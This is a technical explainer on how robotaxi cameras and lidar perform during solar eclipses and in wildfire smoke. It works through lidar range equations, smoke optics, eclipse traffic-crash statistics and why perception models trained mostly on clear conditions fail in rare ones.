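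Street lamps are another likely complication. Many have light sensors, so some would probably come on during totality and create bright points in a dim scene, while others may respond too slowly to come on at all. Other cars' headlamps may also stay off, especially if drivers have to switch them on by hand. There could therefore be unlit cars in the camera's view during the eclipse's twilight, which is less common at dusk because drivers have had time to notice the dark.

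*Examining Autoexposure for Challenging Scenes* (Tedla, Yang and Brown, 2023) found that exposure software still struggles with bright light sources and abrupt changes in lighting. When the researchers compared several methods, most people preferred the pictures from a simple one that sets the exposure by the most eye-catching parts of the scene. These people were judging how the pictures looked, and a pedestrian detector may work best with different ones.

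### Why lidar should do slightly better

Sunlight interferes with lidar because some of it reflects off the scene into the receiver at the same wavelength as the laser pulse. *Simulation-Driven Approach for Occlusion-Based Non-Line-Of-Sight Detection Using a Low-Cost Flash LiDAR* (2026) models sunlight and other background light as photons that arrive at random, spread evenly over the time in which the sensor is detecting light. The laser's photons arrive in a burst, which the receiver has to pick out from the random fluctuations in the background.

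Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, works out what this does to range. In his model, the lidar registers a return only when the pulse is five times as strong as the typical fluctuation. The fluctuation grows with the square root of the sunlight *S*, while the returning pulse weakens with the square of the distance *r*. At the maximum range the pulse only just reaches the threshold:

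*k* / *r*² = 5*c*√*S*, and therefore *r*ₘₐₓ ∝ *S*^(−1/4)

where *k* and *c* depend on the design of the lidar, the target and the air. The background does not weaken with distance in the same way, because the receiver takes in light from a larger patch of a more distant surface.

With 9 per cent of the sunlight left, the formula gives a range 1.8 times as long as in full sun. Bernhard and Petkov found that near-infrared light at 1,020 nanometres fell by a factor of 46,150 during totality, much further than visible light, because less of it scatters into the shadow from outside. For that drop, the formula gives a range almost 15 times as long as in full sun. This is unrealistic because the formula counts only noise from sunlight, and the electronics still produce noise in the dark.

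A more realistic version separates the two. If sunlight accounts for a share *s* of the noise power in full sun, and a fraction *f* of the sunlight remains, then

*r* / *r*₀ = (*sf* + 1 − *s*)^(−1/4)

where *r*₀ is the range in full sun. If half the noise comes from the sun, complete darkness increases the range by 19 per cent. If nine-tenths does, the increase is 78 per cent. The lidar must also lower its detection threshold as the noise falls. With a fixed threshold, it would produce fewer false points but see no further.

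An eclipse should also reduce distance errors in lidars that count single photons. These lidars build up a histogram of photon arrival times over many pulses, and *Photon-Flooded Single-Photon 3D Cameras* (2019) explains that background photons arriving before the laser's can distort it and cause large errors in distance. These errors grow with background light, which an eclipse reduces. In Guo's simulations, this type of detector also has a longer range than the more conventional type once the background is weak enough.

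Other lidar designs have less to gain from the dimmer sunlight of an eclipse. *A trillion frames per second* (2018) notes that sunlight at sea level is nearly ten times weaker at 1,500 nanometres than at about 800, so lidars operating at 1,550 nanometres already face less interference. Some lidars send out a continuous beam of changing frequency rather than pulses, and Guo treats those as immune to background light.

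These conclusions come from calculations, not from testing lidar during an eclipse. But lidar also works without sunlight every night, and the underlying physics is the same, so there is little reason to expect a test to contradict them. The eclipse should not affect radar at all, because radar uses a different part of the spectrum.

### An eclipse recorded by event cameras

Each pixel in an event camera signals separately when the light falling on it changes by a certain proportion, so the camera does not take a series of complete pictures. Because each pixel responds to proportional changes, one can work in a bright part of the scene while its neighbour works in a dark part. *High Speed and High Dynamic Range Video with an Event Camera* puts the dynamic range at 140 decibels, or about 23 stops, compared with 10 stops for a conventional camera.

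In *Looking into the Shadow*, Cladera, Chaney and colleagues (2025) recorded a total solar eclipse with two high-resolution event cameras, which nobody had done before. They moved the tripod by hand to follow the sun, then developed a method to remove the resulting shake from the recording. They also used the data to produce a high-dynamic-range image of the eclipsed sun, and reported that event cameras do this better than conventional ones.

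The recording is good evidence that event cameras can handle extreme contrast in a real eclipse, but much weaker evidence about driving. The cameras were following the sun, where the contrast is greatest, while a car needs to see a dim road. Event cameras are only one of several sensors that might help with that.

### What people do during an eclipse

A solar eclipse can affect traffic for days, even though the moon's shadow passes in minutes. Donald Redelmeier and John Staples, two Canadian physicians, used the US government's register of fatal crashes to compare the three days centred on the August 2017 eclipse with the same days one week earlier and one week later.

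*Solar eclipses associated with increased traffic fatalities*, from the University of Toronto, reports that 741 people were involved in fatal crashes over the three eclipse days, or 10.3 an hour. Over the six comparison days, 1,137 people were involved, or 7.9 an hour. The paper puts the increase in risk at 31 per cent, similar to the increase around Thanksgiving, and links 46 extra deaths to the eclipse.

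The timing and location of the crashes suggest that darkness was not the main cause. Redelmeier said in *April 8 total solar eclipse could bring uptick in fatal car crashes* (Lanese, 2024) that risk fell significantly during the hour of the eclipse, then climbed to nearly 50 per cent above average. In an interview, *Solar Eclipse Raises Risk of Fatal Traffic Accidents*, the researchers added that few crashes were exactly on the path of totality and most were two to four hours' drive away. The risk doubled in the early evening, when many people were presumably driving home.

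The drop during the eclipse doesn't prove that driving in the dark was safe, because many drivers had probably parked to watch. The study counted people in crashes, not crashes per mile driven, so if traffic fell by half, the risk per mile could have risen considerably without raising the count. It also had no data on less serious crashes.

Crashes don't always increase around an eclipse. WYSU's *Good job, Ohio eclipse drivers and visitors!* (2024) reports that crashes in Ohio fell by 6 per cent over the five days around the April 2024 eclipse, compared with the previous week. Traffic rose by more than 70 per cent on one road on the day of the eclipse, but fell by 4.4 per cent across the state. Officials had spent two years preparing, asked visitors to arrive early and stay late, and put extra patrols on the roads. The figures cover crashes of every severity in one state and compare them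 with only one other week, so they don't contradict the national study.

Redelmeier attributes the extra deaths to heavier traffic, unfamiliar routes, speeding, distraction, alcohol and drugs, and people watching from unsafe places at the roadside. A robotaxi still shares the road with people who are drinking or looking at the sky. Before the 2026 eclipse, Motor1 warned French drivers about sudden stops on the hard shoulder and about wearing eclipse glasses, which block almost all light, while driving.

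Better night vision would not help much with some of these hazards. Suppose a spectator steps out from behind a parked car 15 metres ahead of a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h. With half a second to react and the same firm braking of 6 metres per second squared as before, the robotaxi needs 23 metres to stop, so it will hit the person even if its cameras work perfectly. At 30 km/h it needs only 10 metres. Slowing down is therefore the most useful response to a road lined with stopped cars and people looking at the sky, during the bright partial phase as much as in totality.

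### Is an eclipse just a short night?

In terms of brightness alone, a car trained to drive at night is mostly ready for an eclipse, because a camera that can handle an unlit road at night has more than enough light during totality. Fienberg estimates that totality is over ten times as bright as a night with a full moon, and Bernhard and Petkov put it at 35 times. They add that people can still see colours during totality, which is barely possible by moonlight.

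The scene during totality looks less like night, however. Recordings of night driving show many headlamps, tail lights and lit windows under a sky that is dark down to the horizon. During totality, a car may have to detect unlit vehicles against a glowing horizon, with people standing by the road. A detector that has learned to find cars at night mainly by their lamps could do worse in an eclipse, even though there is more light. Light measurements alone are not enough to determine whether it would.

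The comparison fits the partial phase even less well. When the moon covers 91 per cent of the sun's disc, the light level is still 9,000 lux, several times that of an overcast day by Fienberg's figures, and objects still cast shadows.

Totality is also short. It lasted 85 seconds at the Oregon site, in which time a car at 50 km/h would cover about 1.2 kilometres. This limits both the danger to any one car and what a company can record. *Learned Camera Gain and Exposure Control for Improved Visual Feature Detection* points out that ordinary recordings are a poor way to test new exposure software in any case, because the settings used at the time have already shaped the images. If a highlight came out solid white, choosing a shorter exposure later can't recover it. A company could instead film totality with several cameras at different exposures, or simulate the missing images. Otherwise it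 would have to test the new software at the next eclipse.

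## What does wildfire smoke do to cameras and lidar?

Smoke blocks part of the light travelling from an object to a camera and adds scattered daylight. A longer exposure can make up for much of the light lost in an eclipse, when the air stays clear, but it does not help in smoke because it brightens the scattered daylight along with the object. Smoke also blocks and scatters lidar's light, which has to cross the smoke twice, on the way to the object and back.

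### Why smoke turns the sky orange

Most particles in wildfire smoke are less than 2.5 micrometres across, a size class that air-quality agencies call PM2.5. A typical particle measures 0.1 to 0.3 micrometres, less than a wavelength of visible light. Smoke particles remove light from a beam by scattering and absorbing it. The extinction coefficient *β* combines the two effects and gives the rate of loss per metre, so the share of light still in the beam after a distance *d* is exp(−*βd*).

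Particles this small remove blue light faster than red. A common approximation is

*β* ∝ *λ*^(−*a*)

where *λ* is the wavelength and *a* depends mainly on the size of the particles. Air molecules are far smaller than the wavelength and have an *a* of about 4, which is why a clear sky is blue. For fresh smoke, *a* usually lies between 1 and 2. For fog, whose droplets are much larger than the wavelength, it is close to 0, so fog looks white or grey.

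If *a* is 1.6, smoke removes blue light (450 nanometres) 1.8 times as fast as red light (650 nanometres). A layer that lets through 13 per cent of the red lets through about 3 per cent of the blue. Doubling the layer's thickness leaves 1.8 per cent of the red and less than 0.1 per cent of the blue. Some organic compounds in smoke also absorb blue light more strongly than red, which deepens the colour.

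Photographs published by Arab News show the result in San Francisco on 9 September 2020: the Bay Bridge under a dark orange sky. The calculation overstates the darkness because much of the scattered light still reaches the ground after changing direction several times.

The colour of the sky is a poor guide to how far a car's cameras and lidar can detect objects. The sky's colour is affected by smoke at every height, while the sensors work horizontally through the air at street level. A high layer of smoke can turn the sky orange while the streets below stay fairly clear, and smoke from a burning vehicle can fill a street under a blue sky.

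### How smoke washes out a picture

The standard model of a hazy image adds together two kinds of light:

image = scene × *t* + airlight × (1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−*βd*)

Here "scene" is the brightness an object would have in clear air, and *t* is the share of its light that gets through the smoke. Airlight is light that the smoke scatters towards the camera. By day it comes mostly from the sun and sky, and at night much of it can come from the car's headlamps.

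Suppose a camera records brightness from 0 to 255. In clear air, a dark coat has a value of 20 and the road behind it 120. The airlight in the smoke has a value of 200. If the smoke lets 67 per cent of the light through, the coat rises to 79 and the road to 146. The difference between them shrinks from 100 to 67, which is still easy to detect. If only 2 per cent gets through, the values are 196 and 198, and ordinary image noise can hide the difference.

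The same model gives the usual rule for visibility. A dark object seen against the sky loses contrast in proportion to *t*, and by convention a person can no longer make it out when 2 per cent of the contrast is left. Setting exp(−*βV*) to 0.02 gives

*V* = ln(50) / *β* ≈ 3.9 / *β*

Some instruments use a contrast limit of 5 per cent, which changes the 3.9 to 3.0 and shortens the reported visibility by about a quarter in the same smoke. Both limits describe human eyesight. A detector may need more contrast than a person does, or it may need less if the camera has little noise.

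Software can try to reverse the damage by solving the equation for the scene:

scene = (image − airlight × (1 − *t*)) / *t*

Dividing by *t* also multiplies the noise, by 1.5 when *t* is 0.67 and by 50 when it is 0.02. The software has to estimate *t* for each pixel, and *t* depends on the distance to the object and the amount of smoke in between. Smoke swirls, so an estimate that fits one part of the picture may be wrong a few pixels away.

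To check such methods, researchers need matching pictures with and without smoke. *SmokeBench* (Jin, Chen and Yang, 2025) provides real pairs for surveillance cameras in the early stages of a fire. These pairs are fairly easy to collect with a fixed camera, because it can photograph the same view before the smoke arrives. *A Multi-purpose Realistic Haze Benchmark with Quantifiable Haze Levels and Ground Truth* (2022) pairs images from a small drone and a ground robot, and reports laser measurements of how much red light gets through the smoke. Researchers can use these measurements to find the density at which a method stops working, which they couldn't do with only a label such as "heavy smoke".

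### Colours and traffic lights

Cameras adjust the balance of red, green and blue so that white objects look white under different light. Under an orange sky, the blue pixels might collect only a fifth as many photons as the red ones. The camera can multiply the blue values by five to correct the colour, but random variation in the photon count will leave them about 2.2 times as noisy as the red ones.

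When a camera corrects for an orange sky, it strengthens blue and weakens red across the whole picture. This distorts the colour of traffic lights, which produce their own light and are not tinted by the sky. Without the correction, an amber lamp would stand out less from the orange background. Either effect could confuse software that relies on colour, but the position of the lit lamp still helps to identify it.

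The visibility rule applies to dark objects, and bright lamps can be seen from farther away. If a green light were 100 times as bright as the smoke behind it and visibility were 50 metres, the lamp would remain at least 2 per cent brighter than its surroundings out to about 110 metres. A car 100 metres away could therefore detect the green light but not a pedestrian on the crossing beneath it.

### Lidar light crosses the smoke twice

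In the lidar equation, the share of light that survives the trip through the air is exp(−2*αR*) when smoke fills the whole path, so

*P* ∝ *ρ* × exp(−2*αR*) / *R*²

where *ρ* is the reflectance of the object, *R* its distance and *α* the extinction coefficient at the laser's wavelength. As Alavi, Illing and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantifying Automotive Lidar System Uncertainty in Adverse Weather*, the 2 accounts for the journey to the object and back.

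Lidar loses dark objects first because they reflect less light. In the simulations in *Analysis of Automotive Lidar Corner Cases Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025), a black car reflects 4 per cent of the laser light and a white one 80 per cent. A black car 23 metres away returned no points once visibility in fog fell below 140 metres. In the earlier study by Alavi and colleagues, a car with 80 per cent reflectance at the same distance kept nearly all its points until visibility fell to about 40 metres.

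The later study also estimates the highest speed at which a car could still stop for a stationary black vehicle. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, its estimate is 66 km/h on a dry road. This is optimistic because it assumes braking at 10 metres per second squared and leaves no time to react. At that rate the car needs about 17 metres to stop, which is roughly the distance at which the lidar would detect the black vehicle, according to the lidar equation. With half a second to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the safe speed is closer to 40 km/h.

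### Haze and a plume compared

Haze with 500 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre has more than three times the 150 that Alavi and colleagues give for very polluted air. If each gram of particles blocks as much green light as an opaque sheet of 4 square metres, a typical value for wildfire smoke, then *β* is 0.0005 × 4 = 0.002 per metre, and visibility is about 2 kilometres. Values of 3 to 5 square metres per gram would give 2.6 to 1.6 kilometres.

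The laser loses less, because its wavelength of 905 nanometres is longer than that of green light, at 550. With *a* = 1.6,

*α* = 0.002 × (905 / 550)^(−1.6) ≈ 0.0009 per metre

and the share of the signal that survives the round trip to an object 200 metres away is exp(−2 × 0.0009 × 200), or 70 per cent. The result is 61 per cent if *a* is 1 and 74 per cent if it is 2. A camera looking at the same object keeps 67 per cent of its contrast, so in this haze the laser's longer wavelength roughly makes up for its longer journey.

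In a plume with a visibility of 50 metres, *β* is 0.078 per metre. It is less clear how much the longer wavelength helps in smoke this thick. In fog it hardly helps. When visibility is 100 metres, the formula that Alavi and colleagues use gives an extinction of 0.0391 per metre at 905 nanometres, almost exactly what the visibility rule gives for visible light.

The evidence conflicts on whether longer wavelengths penetrate dense smoke better. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) cites a laboratory experiment in which wavelengths from 600 to 1,500 nanometres suffered the same loss in fog and smoke when visibility was below 500 metres. But *Robust real-time 3D imaging of moving scenes through atmospheric obscurant* (Tobin, Halimi and colleagues, 2021) reports that artificial smoke made of oil droplets a few micrometres across weakened light at 1,550 nanometres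 much less than light at 637. Different particle sizes could explain the difference. The table therefore gives two versions of the plume, one with equal losses at both wavelengths and one with the same *a* as the haze.

| | Haze, 2 km visibility | Plume, 50 m visibility, equal losses | Plume, 50 m visibility, *a* = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction of green light (per metre) | 0.002 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
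| Extinction at 905 nm (per metre) | 0.0009 | 0.078 | 0.035 |
| Camera contrast left at 50 m | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| Lidar signal left from 50 m | 91% | 0.04% | 3% |
| Range of a lidar that reaches 200 m in clear air | 171 m | 26 m | 43 m |

The last row gives the distance at which the signal in smoke is as weak as the signal from 200 metres in clear air. If the 200 metres is the range for a white car that reflects 80 per cent of the light, the lidar would detect a pedestrian in a coat that reflects 10 per cent only within about 18 metres in the denser version of the plume. That is less than the 23 metres a robotaxi needs to stop from 50 km/h.

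These figures are for smoke that fills the whole path. If the plume is only 10 metres thick, with clear air on both sides, about 46 per cent of the camera's contrast and 21 per cent of the lidar signal remain even at the higher extinction. A car outside a thin plume may therefore detect a person on the far side whom it would miss if smoke filled the street between them.

*Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, a 2021 survey, rates the effect on lidar as 1 in haze with more than 2 kilometres of visibility and 5 in dense smoke or mist with less than 100 metres. A rating of 3 already means perception errors up to 30 per cent of the time.

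One published result contradicts the haze example. In a simulation by Alavi and colleagues, a lidar loses every point on a white car 23 metres away when fine particles reach about 120 micrograms per cubic metre. This result is almost certainly wrong. Their formula gives an extinction of 0.038 per metre at 40 micrograms, nearly the same as in fog with 100 metres of visibility. Drivers would notice visibility that low, but the follow-up study, which uses the same model, notes that Stuttgart reached 40 micrograms in the winter of 2019 without obvious air pollution.

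### Points where there is nothing solid

Smoke also scatters some of the laser light straight back to the sensor. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) models this effect in fog. Fog returns a little light from every part of the beam's path. Together, these returns form an echo that peaks close to the sensor and is broader than the short echo from a solid object. If that peak is stronger than the object's echo, the lidar can report the distance to the fog instead of the object.

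Smoke can produce as strong an echo as a person while reflecting far less light, because it can be much closer to the sensor. If smoke is 3 metres away and a person is 20 metres away, the difference in distance alone makes the smoke's echo 44 times as strong for the same reflectance. In the denser version of the plume, the extra 17 metres of smoke, which the light crosses twice, weakens the person's echo by another factor of 14. The smoke therefore needs only about a six-hundredth of the person's reflectance to produce an equal echo.

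False points appear unevenly around the car. In a foggy scene that Hahner and colleagues examined, the lidar produced many false points towards open space on one side of the road and few towards a hill on the other, because the hill's echo was stronger than the fog's. By the same reasoning, a car in smoke could produce the most false points along an empty road ahead, where no nearby object returns a strong echo.

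The planning software may treat a dense cluster of these points as an obstacle. *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (2021) warns that this could trigger emergency braking, which is one possible explanation for what the Zoox car did in Las Vegas.

A car can remove some of the false lidar points caused by smoke by checking their brightness. *Efficient Real-time Smoke Filtration with 3D LiDAR for Search and Rescue* (Kyuroson, Koval and Nikolakopoulos, 2023) describes a filter for robots working underground. It discards weak returns, because smoke particles usually reflect little light, and then removes points with few neighbours, including any with six or fewer others within 5 centimetres.

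That setting may suit a slow robot in a tunnel, but it would be dangerous on a road. If a lidar's points are 9 centimetres apart horizontally at 50 metres, the filter would delete every point on a pedestrian at that distance. A strict brightness filter could also remove real people along with phantom obstacles, because a dark coat behind smoke returns little light, as smoke does.

The colour of the smoke probably matters too. Soot absorbs much of the light it blocks, and Alavi and colleagues calculate that its backscatter coefficient, which governs how much light returns to the sensor, is about 4 per cent of its extinction coefficient, compared with 69 per cent for fog. Black smoke from a burning vehicle might therefore hide objects without creating many false points, while pale smoke from damp vegetation might do both. But in an older model, the figure for fog is about a hundred times lower,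 so predictions of false points are much less certain than predictions of fading.

*Reading the Fog* describes a way to estimate the density of fog from the false lidar points it produces between half a metre and 3 metres from the sensor. The brightness *I* of these points falls with distance *r* roughly as exp(−2*αr*), so a graph of ln *I* against *r* has a slope of −2*α*, and dividing the slope by −2 gives the extinction coefficient *α*. This works best if the air ahead is like the air around the car, which is often true in fog. At the edge of a smoke plume, however, the first 3 metres can be clear while the next 30 are smoky.

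### What lidar measurements show

The most useful tests took place in fog, because a chamber can hold it at a steady density. In a chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France, Bijelic and colleagues tested four 905-nanometre lidars from two manufacturers, moving flat targets to find the greatest distance at which each lidar could detect them. When visibility was below 40 metres, the lidars could not detect even a target that reflected 90 per cent of the light at 25 metres.

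The lidar equation predicts this well. Two of the sensors had a stated range of 120 metres for an object reflecting 80 per cent of the light. At a visibility of 40 metres, the predicted range falls to 19 metres, or 22 metres using the 5 per cent definition of visibility.

These are older sensors, and newer ones are more sensitive, but greater sensitivity adds little range in dense fog. Detecting a signal ten times weaker would extend a lidar's range from 120 to about 380 metres in clear air, but only from 19 to 27 metres in the same fog, because each extra metre of fog removes a fixed share of the remaining light.

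Bijelic and colleagues also tested different lidar settings. More laser power increased the range, but in bad conditions the sensors' automatic control set the power to level 5 of 7 on average. The researchers suspect that strong echoes from nearby fog caused the control to register the signal as adequate. Some lidars can report the last echo of each pulse instead of the strongest, which helps when fog lies in front of an object. Using several echoes and adjusting the noise threshold increased the range by only a few metres in total.

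A lidar can still work in extremely thick fog if the object is close enough. *Impact of Fog Particles on 1.55 μm Automotive LiDAR Sensor Performance* (Zhan and Northrop, 2021) reports that a 1,550-nanometre lidar could measure its target in a laboratory chamber when visibility was below 6 metres. This is consistent with the other results. At a visibility of 6 metres, an object 3 metres away still returns about 2 per cent of its normal signal, which may be enough at such short range, but an object 20 metres away would return almost nothing.

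Tests in outdoor fog show that a result for one lidar may not apply to another. Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues ran three lidars for six months at an airfield in Darmstadt, Germany (*Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, 2022). One began to report false points when visibility fell below 2,500 metres and another below 800 metres, while the third produced almost none. All three work on the same principle at similar wavelengths, so the difference probably comes from how each sensor processes its signals.

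Linnhoff and colleagues also found that all three lidars rapidly lost points on targets 50 to 66 metres away when visibility fell to around 2,000 metres. This is hard to explain, because fog of that density should remove only about a fifth to a quarter of the signal at those distances. Their visibility meter faced away from the targets and recorded one average per minute, so it may have missed thicker patches of fog in front of the lidars.

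Measurements in smoke are scarcer and mostly use artificial smoke. In *Depth Imaging Through Smoke Using Nonparametric Estimation for Array Gm-APD LiDAR*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026) placed 5 metres of artificial smoke between a 1,064-nanometre lidar and targets about 33 to 36 metres away. At first the smoke blocked 98 per cent of the pixels. It was 5.1 attenuation lengths thick. Each attenuation length cuts light to 37 per cent of its previous strength, so only about one part in 27,000 of the normal signal survived the round trip.

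Zhang and colleagues found that the lidar echo from smoke was often stronger than the echo from the target. Kyuroson and colleagues observed that smoke echoes are weak compared with those from a solid object in clear air. But the echo from an object behind dense smoke can be even weaker, in which case software that picks the strongest echo measures the distance to the smoke.

One solution uses the shape of the echo, because smoke stretches a pulse more than a solid surface does. The software compares each echo with a clean pulse, removes those that differ too much and combines several images. When the smoke was 2.29 attenuation lengths thick and blocked 96 per cent of the pixels, this method recovered the correct distance for 71 per cent of the blocked pixels, compared with 38 per cent for the conventional method. It did so with only about 1 per cent of the light returning, so there is room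 for better software before the signal becomes too weak to use.

Tobin and colleagues tested a lidar at longer distances, using a 1,550-nanometre system that counts single photons. They filled a 10-metre tent with oil smoke and recorded moving people behind it, at 50 metres indoors and 150 metres outdoors, through about five attenuation lengths. But the image was only 32 by 32 pixels, and the smoke was tens of metres from the sensor, where it causes weaker false echoes than smoke around a car would. The detector also recorded for only 20 nanoseconds at a time, which covers 3 metres of depth. That was enough because the researchers knew where the people were, but a car approaching a fire would have to search the whole road.

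The closest test to driving is LiSmoke, a set of recordings that Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Physically-Based LiDAR Smoke Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*. They mounted a lidar on the roof of a car and released smoke around vehicles and pedestrians outdoors, using canisters from fire-safety training. LiSmoke contains 4,900 frames in light smoke and 4,400 in heavy smoke. The smoke changed the brightness of points, shifted their distances and left parts of objects missing, which made detectors trained in clear air perform much worse.

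Zheng and colleagues distinguished light from heavy smoke by how much smoke they released, not by measured visibility, so their recordings are difficult to compare with the fog-chamber results. A transmissometer, which measures how much of a light beam gets through, would solve this problem cheaply. Canister smoke may also differ from wildfire smoke in particle size and in how much light the particles absorb, and resolving that requires recordings near real fires.

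### Ash on the sensor

Fires also produce ash, whose flakes are large enough to settle on a car. Unlike smoke in the air, ash on a sensor's cover weakens the signal from every distance equally and stays there after the car has left the smoke.

A thin, even film that lets through 80 per cent of the light has little effect on a camera's exposure. If a lidar sends and receives through the same cover, its light crosses the film twice and 64 per cent gets through. Because the returned signal falls with the square of distance (the *R*² in the lidar equation), this loss shortens the lidar's range in clear air by 20 per cent, from 200 metres to 160.

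Ash rarely settles evenly on a sensor. A flake on a camera's cover is too close to be in focus, so it usually appears as a soft grey patch. It also scatters light across the picture, especially when the sun or oncoming headlights shine directly on it. On a lidar, a large flake can block some beams almost completely, so every scan's point cloud has a gap in the same direction from the car. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* rates contamination over a lidar's emitter as 3, well above haze and below dense smoke.

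A gap that moves with the car is easier to recognise than smoke, and a wiper, air jet or washer may be able to clear the cover. Dry ash should blow off fairly easily, but too little washer fluid could turn a thick layer into a smear. Linnhoff and colleagues built a roof over their sensors to keep water and snow off the covers, and chamber tests of fog don't involve ash, so a car that performs well in those tests could still do worse after an hour parked downwind of a fire.

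## Why do perception models fail in conditions they were not trained on?

Engineers train a perception model to minimize its average error across the training data. Smoke and eclipses make up almost none of that data, so a model can fail in both and still have a very low average error. More varied training data should help in an eclipse, because the camera still records the information the model needs, but it cannot help in smoke so dense that no usable light from a pedestrian reaches the sensor.

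### A good average can hide a rare failure

Let *x* be a sensor reading and *p*(*x*) the share of the training data that looks like it. Training adjusts the model to minimise

error in training = ∑ *p*(*x*) × loss(*x*)

where loss(*x*) is a penalty for the model's mistakes on *x*. On the road, readings turn up in different proportions, *q*(*x*), so the error that matters is

error in use = ∑ *q*(*x*) × loss(*x*)

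Distribution shift means that *q* differs from *p*.

Suppose one training frame in 100,000 shows dense smoke, and the model's loss is 0.1 on an ordinary frame and 2 on a smoky one. Cutting the loss on smoky frames to zero would lower the average loss by 0.00002. Cutting the loss on ordinary frames by 0.1% would lower the average five times as much, so training does little to improve the model's performance in smoke.

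A standard remedy is to multiply each example's loss by *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) are the probability densities of input *x* in training and in use. This gives more weight to conditions that are rarer in training than in use. Because *p*(*x*) cancels, the reweighted training error equals the error in use, provided that the training data include some examples of every condition the car will meet. Where *p*(*x*) is zero, there are no examples to reweight. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the reweighted error is then always lower than the true error, so a developer who relied on it would overestimate the model's safety.

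Fang and colleagues illustrate this with points in four squares, where the training data cover only the two on the left. Reweighting worked on all four squares with one arrangement of the classes but failed completely with another. Their method, which also trains directly on examples from the missing region, succeeded in both arrangements with just one extra labelled point per square. Real driving scenes vary far more than points in a square, but the same principle applies. A few real recordings of smoke can provide information that no reweighting of clear-air data can.

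Having only a few such examples causes a different problem. *Mandoline* (2021), a study of how to evaluate models under distribution shift, points out that when training and test data barely overlap, a few examples receive very large weights and the effective sample size shrinks. This size is usually calculated as (∑*w*)² / ∑*w*², where *w* is the weight of each example. If 100 of a million frames show smoke, reweighting them to represent a drive that is half smoke gives each smoky frame a weight of 5,000 and each clear one about 0.5. The effective sample size is then only about 400. If the 100 smoky frames came from one afternoon on one street, they provide even less information.

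A network produces an output even when an image is unfamiliar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, outputs often moved towards a constant, the best guess one could make without seeing the input. Each layer of a network responds to patterns that were common in training. An unfamiliar image matches these patterns less well, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers, and the output depends more on fixed numbers that the network adds at each layer.

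For a network that steers, the best guess without seeing the road is probably close to straight ahead. For a detector, it is "no object", because most places in most scenes are empty. A detector that falls back on this guess would be more likely to miss a pedestrian than to report one who isn't there, and a miss is the more dangerous error. Kang and colleagues tested image and text models on eight datasets, none of them for driving, and found exceptions to this fallback, such as images designed to fool a network. Smoke also creates false lidar points, which may well cause a detector to report objects that aren't there.

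### Unfamiliar scenes and missing information

The error in a new condition has two parts:

error in use = error of the best possible model + avoidable error

Some of a perception model's error in a given condition is unavoidable, because even the best possible model, with unlimited training data from exactly that condition, would still make it. Training can reduce only the avoidable error, so how much it can help depends on which part is larger.

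Most of the error in an eclipse should be avoidable. The nearest evidence comes from night driving. For *DarkDriving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an automated car repeat the same routes by day and by night on a closed test field in China, and matched 9,538 pairs of images to within a few centimetres. A detector pretrained on general photographs had an average precision of 31.6 for cars at night. Further training on daytime images from the test field lowered its night score to 16.6.

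Wang and colleagues then trained a separate network to brighten the night images, and the same day-trained detector scored 55.0 on the brightened versions. Brightening can't reveal a car that left no trace in the image, so the original night images must have contained much of the information the detector needed. But the test images came from the same drives as the training images, with parked cars in the same places, so the brightening network may have partly memorised the scenery. On nuScenes, a public dataset from other roads, it raised a camera-only detector's night score only from 13.4 to 14.8. The researchers brightened just one of the six camera views there, which also limited the gain.

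Dense smoke is different because even the best possible model does badly in it. If smoke completely hides a crossing where a pedestrian is standing one time in fifty, the best any model can do is report a pedestrian with 2 per cent confidence every time, which is too low for the car to act on. Labelling the hidden pedestrians in the training data would let the model estimate how often people stand there, but it still couldn't tell whether someone is there now.

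Information can also be lost after it reaches the sensor. A lidar records the strength of the returning light over time, then typically reports only the two or three strongest peaks in each direction. *Fog-FWL* (Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss by saving the complete signal from parked vehicles 10 to 20 metres away, with machine-made fog released in front of them. In the densest fog, where the vehicles' echoes had less than 40 per cent of their clear-air strength, the vehicle was among the three strongest peaks in only 34.9 per cent of the directions where the beam should have hit it. In moderate fog the figure was 65.8 per cent.

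A detector that receives only the finished point cloud can't recover the objects missing from it, however much smoke its training data contain. Reading the complete signal might let a detector recover some of them, but not all. Ikeda and colleagues used a clear scan to locate each object, so their count of missed objects includes any for which the fog left no peak in the signal.

An eclipse or a fire can also change what people do. A car stopped on the hard shoulder looks the same on the day of an eclipse as on any other, but its passengers are more likely to get out and look up. In the notation above, the readings *x* are familiar, but the right response to them has changed. The software that predicts people's movements needs examples of unusual behaviour, and better images do not replace them.

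*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two well-known driving models, UniAD and VAD, among simulated vehicles that were made to behave awkwardly. Both models drove well in steady traffic but notably worse in this test. People watching an eclipse should have a milder effect, since they are not trying to cause a collision.

### Tests with corrupted images and point clouds

Researchers can't arrange smoke or fog for every experiment, so they usually alter ordinary recordings with software and measure how much worse a model does. In one of the largest recent tests, *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) tested a Volkswagen Passat on camera images and lidar data with 72 kinds of corruption, including smoke, fog, glare and darkness. The team first corrupted recordings, then live data while the car drove at 20 km/h past parked vehicles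 on a public street without lane markings.

Results on recordings only moderately predicted results on the road. For the camera model, a small network that turns images directly into steering, the correlation between error on recordings and failure on the road was 0.56. None of the five worst corruptions on recordings was among the five that caused the most failures on the road. Heavy image compression, for example, caused less than half the average steering error of simulated raindrops on recordings, but the car veered off course with the compression and completed the route with the strongest raindrops. A steering error changes the car's position and therefore its next image, so small errors can build up on the road in a way they cannot on a recording.

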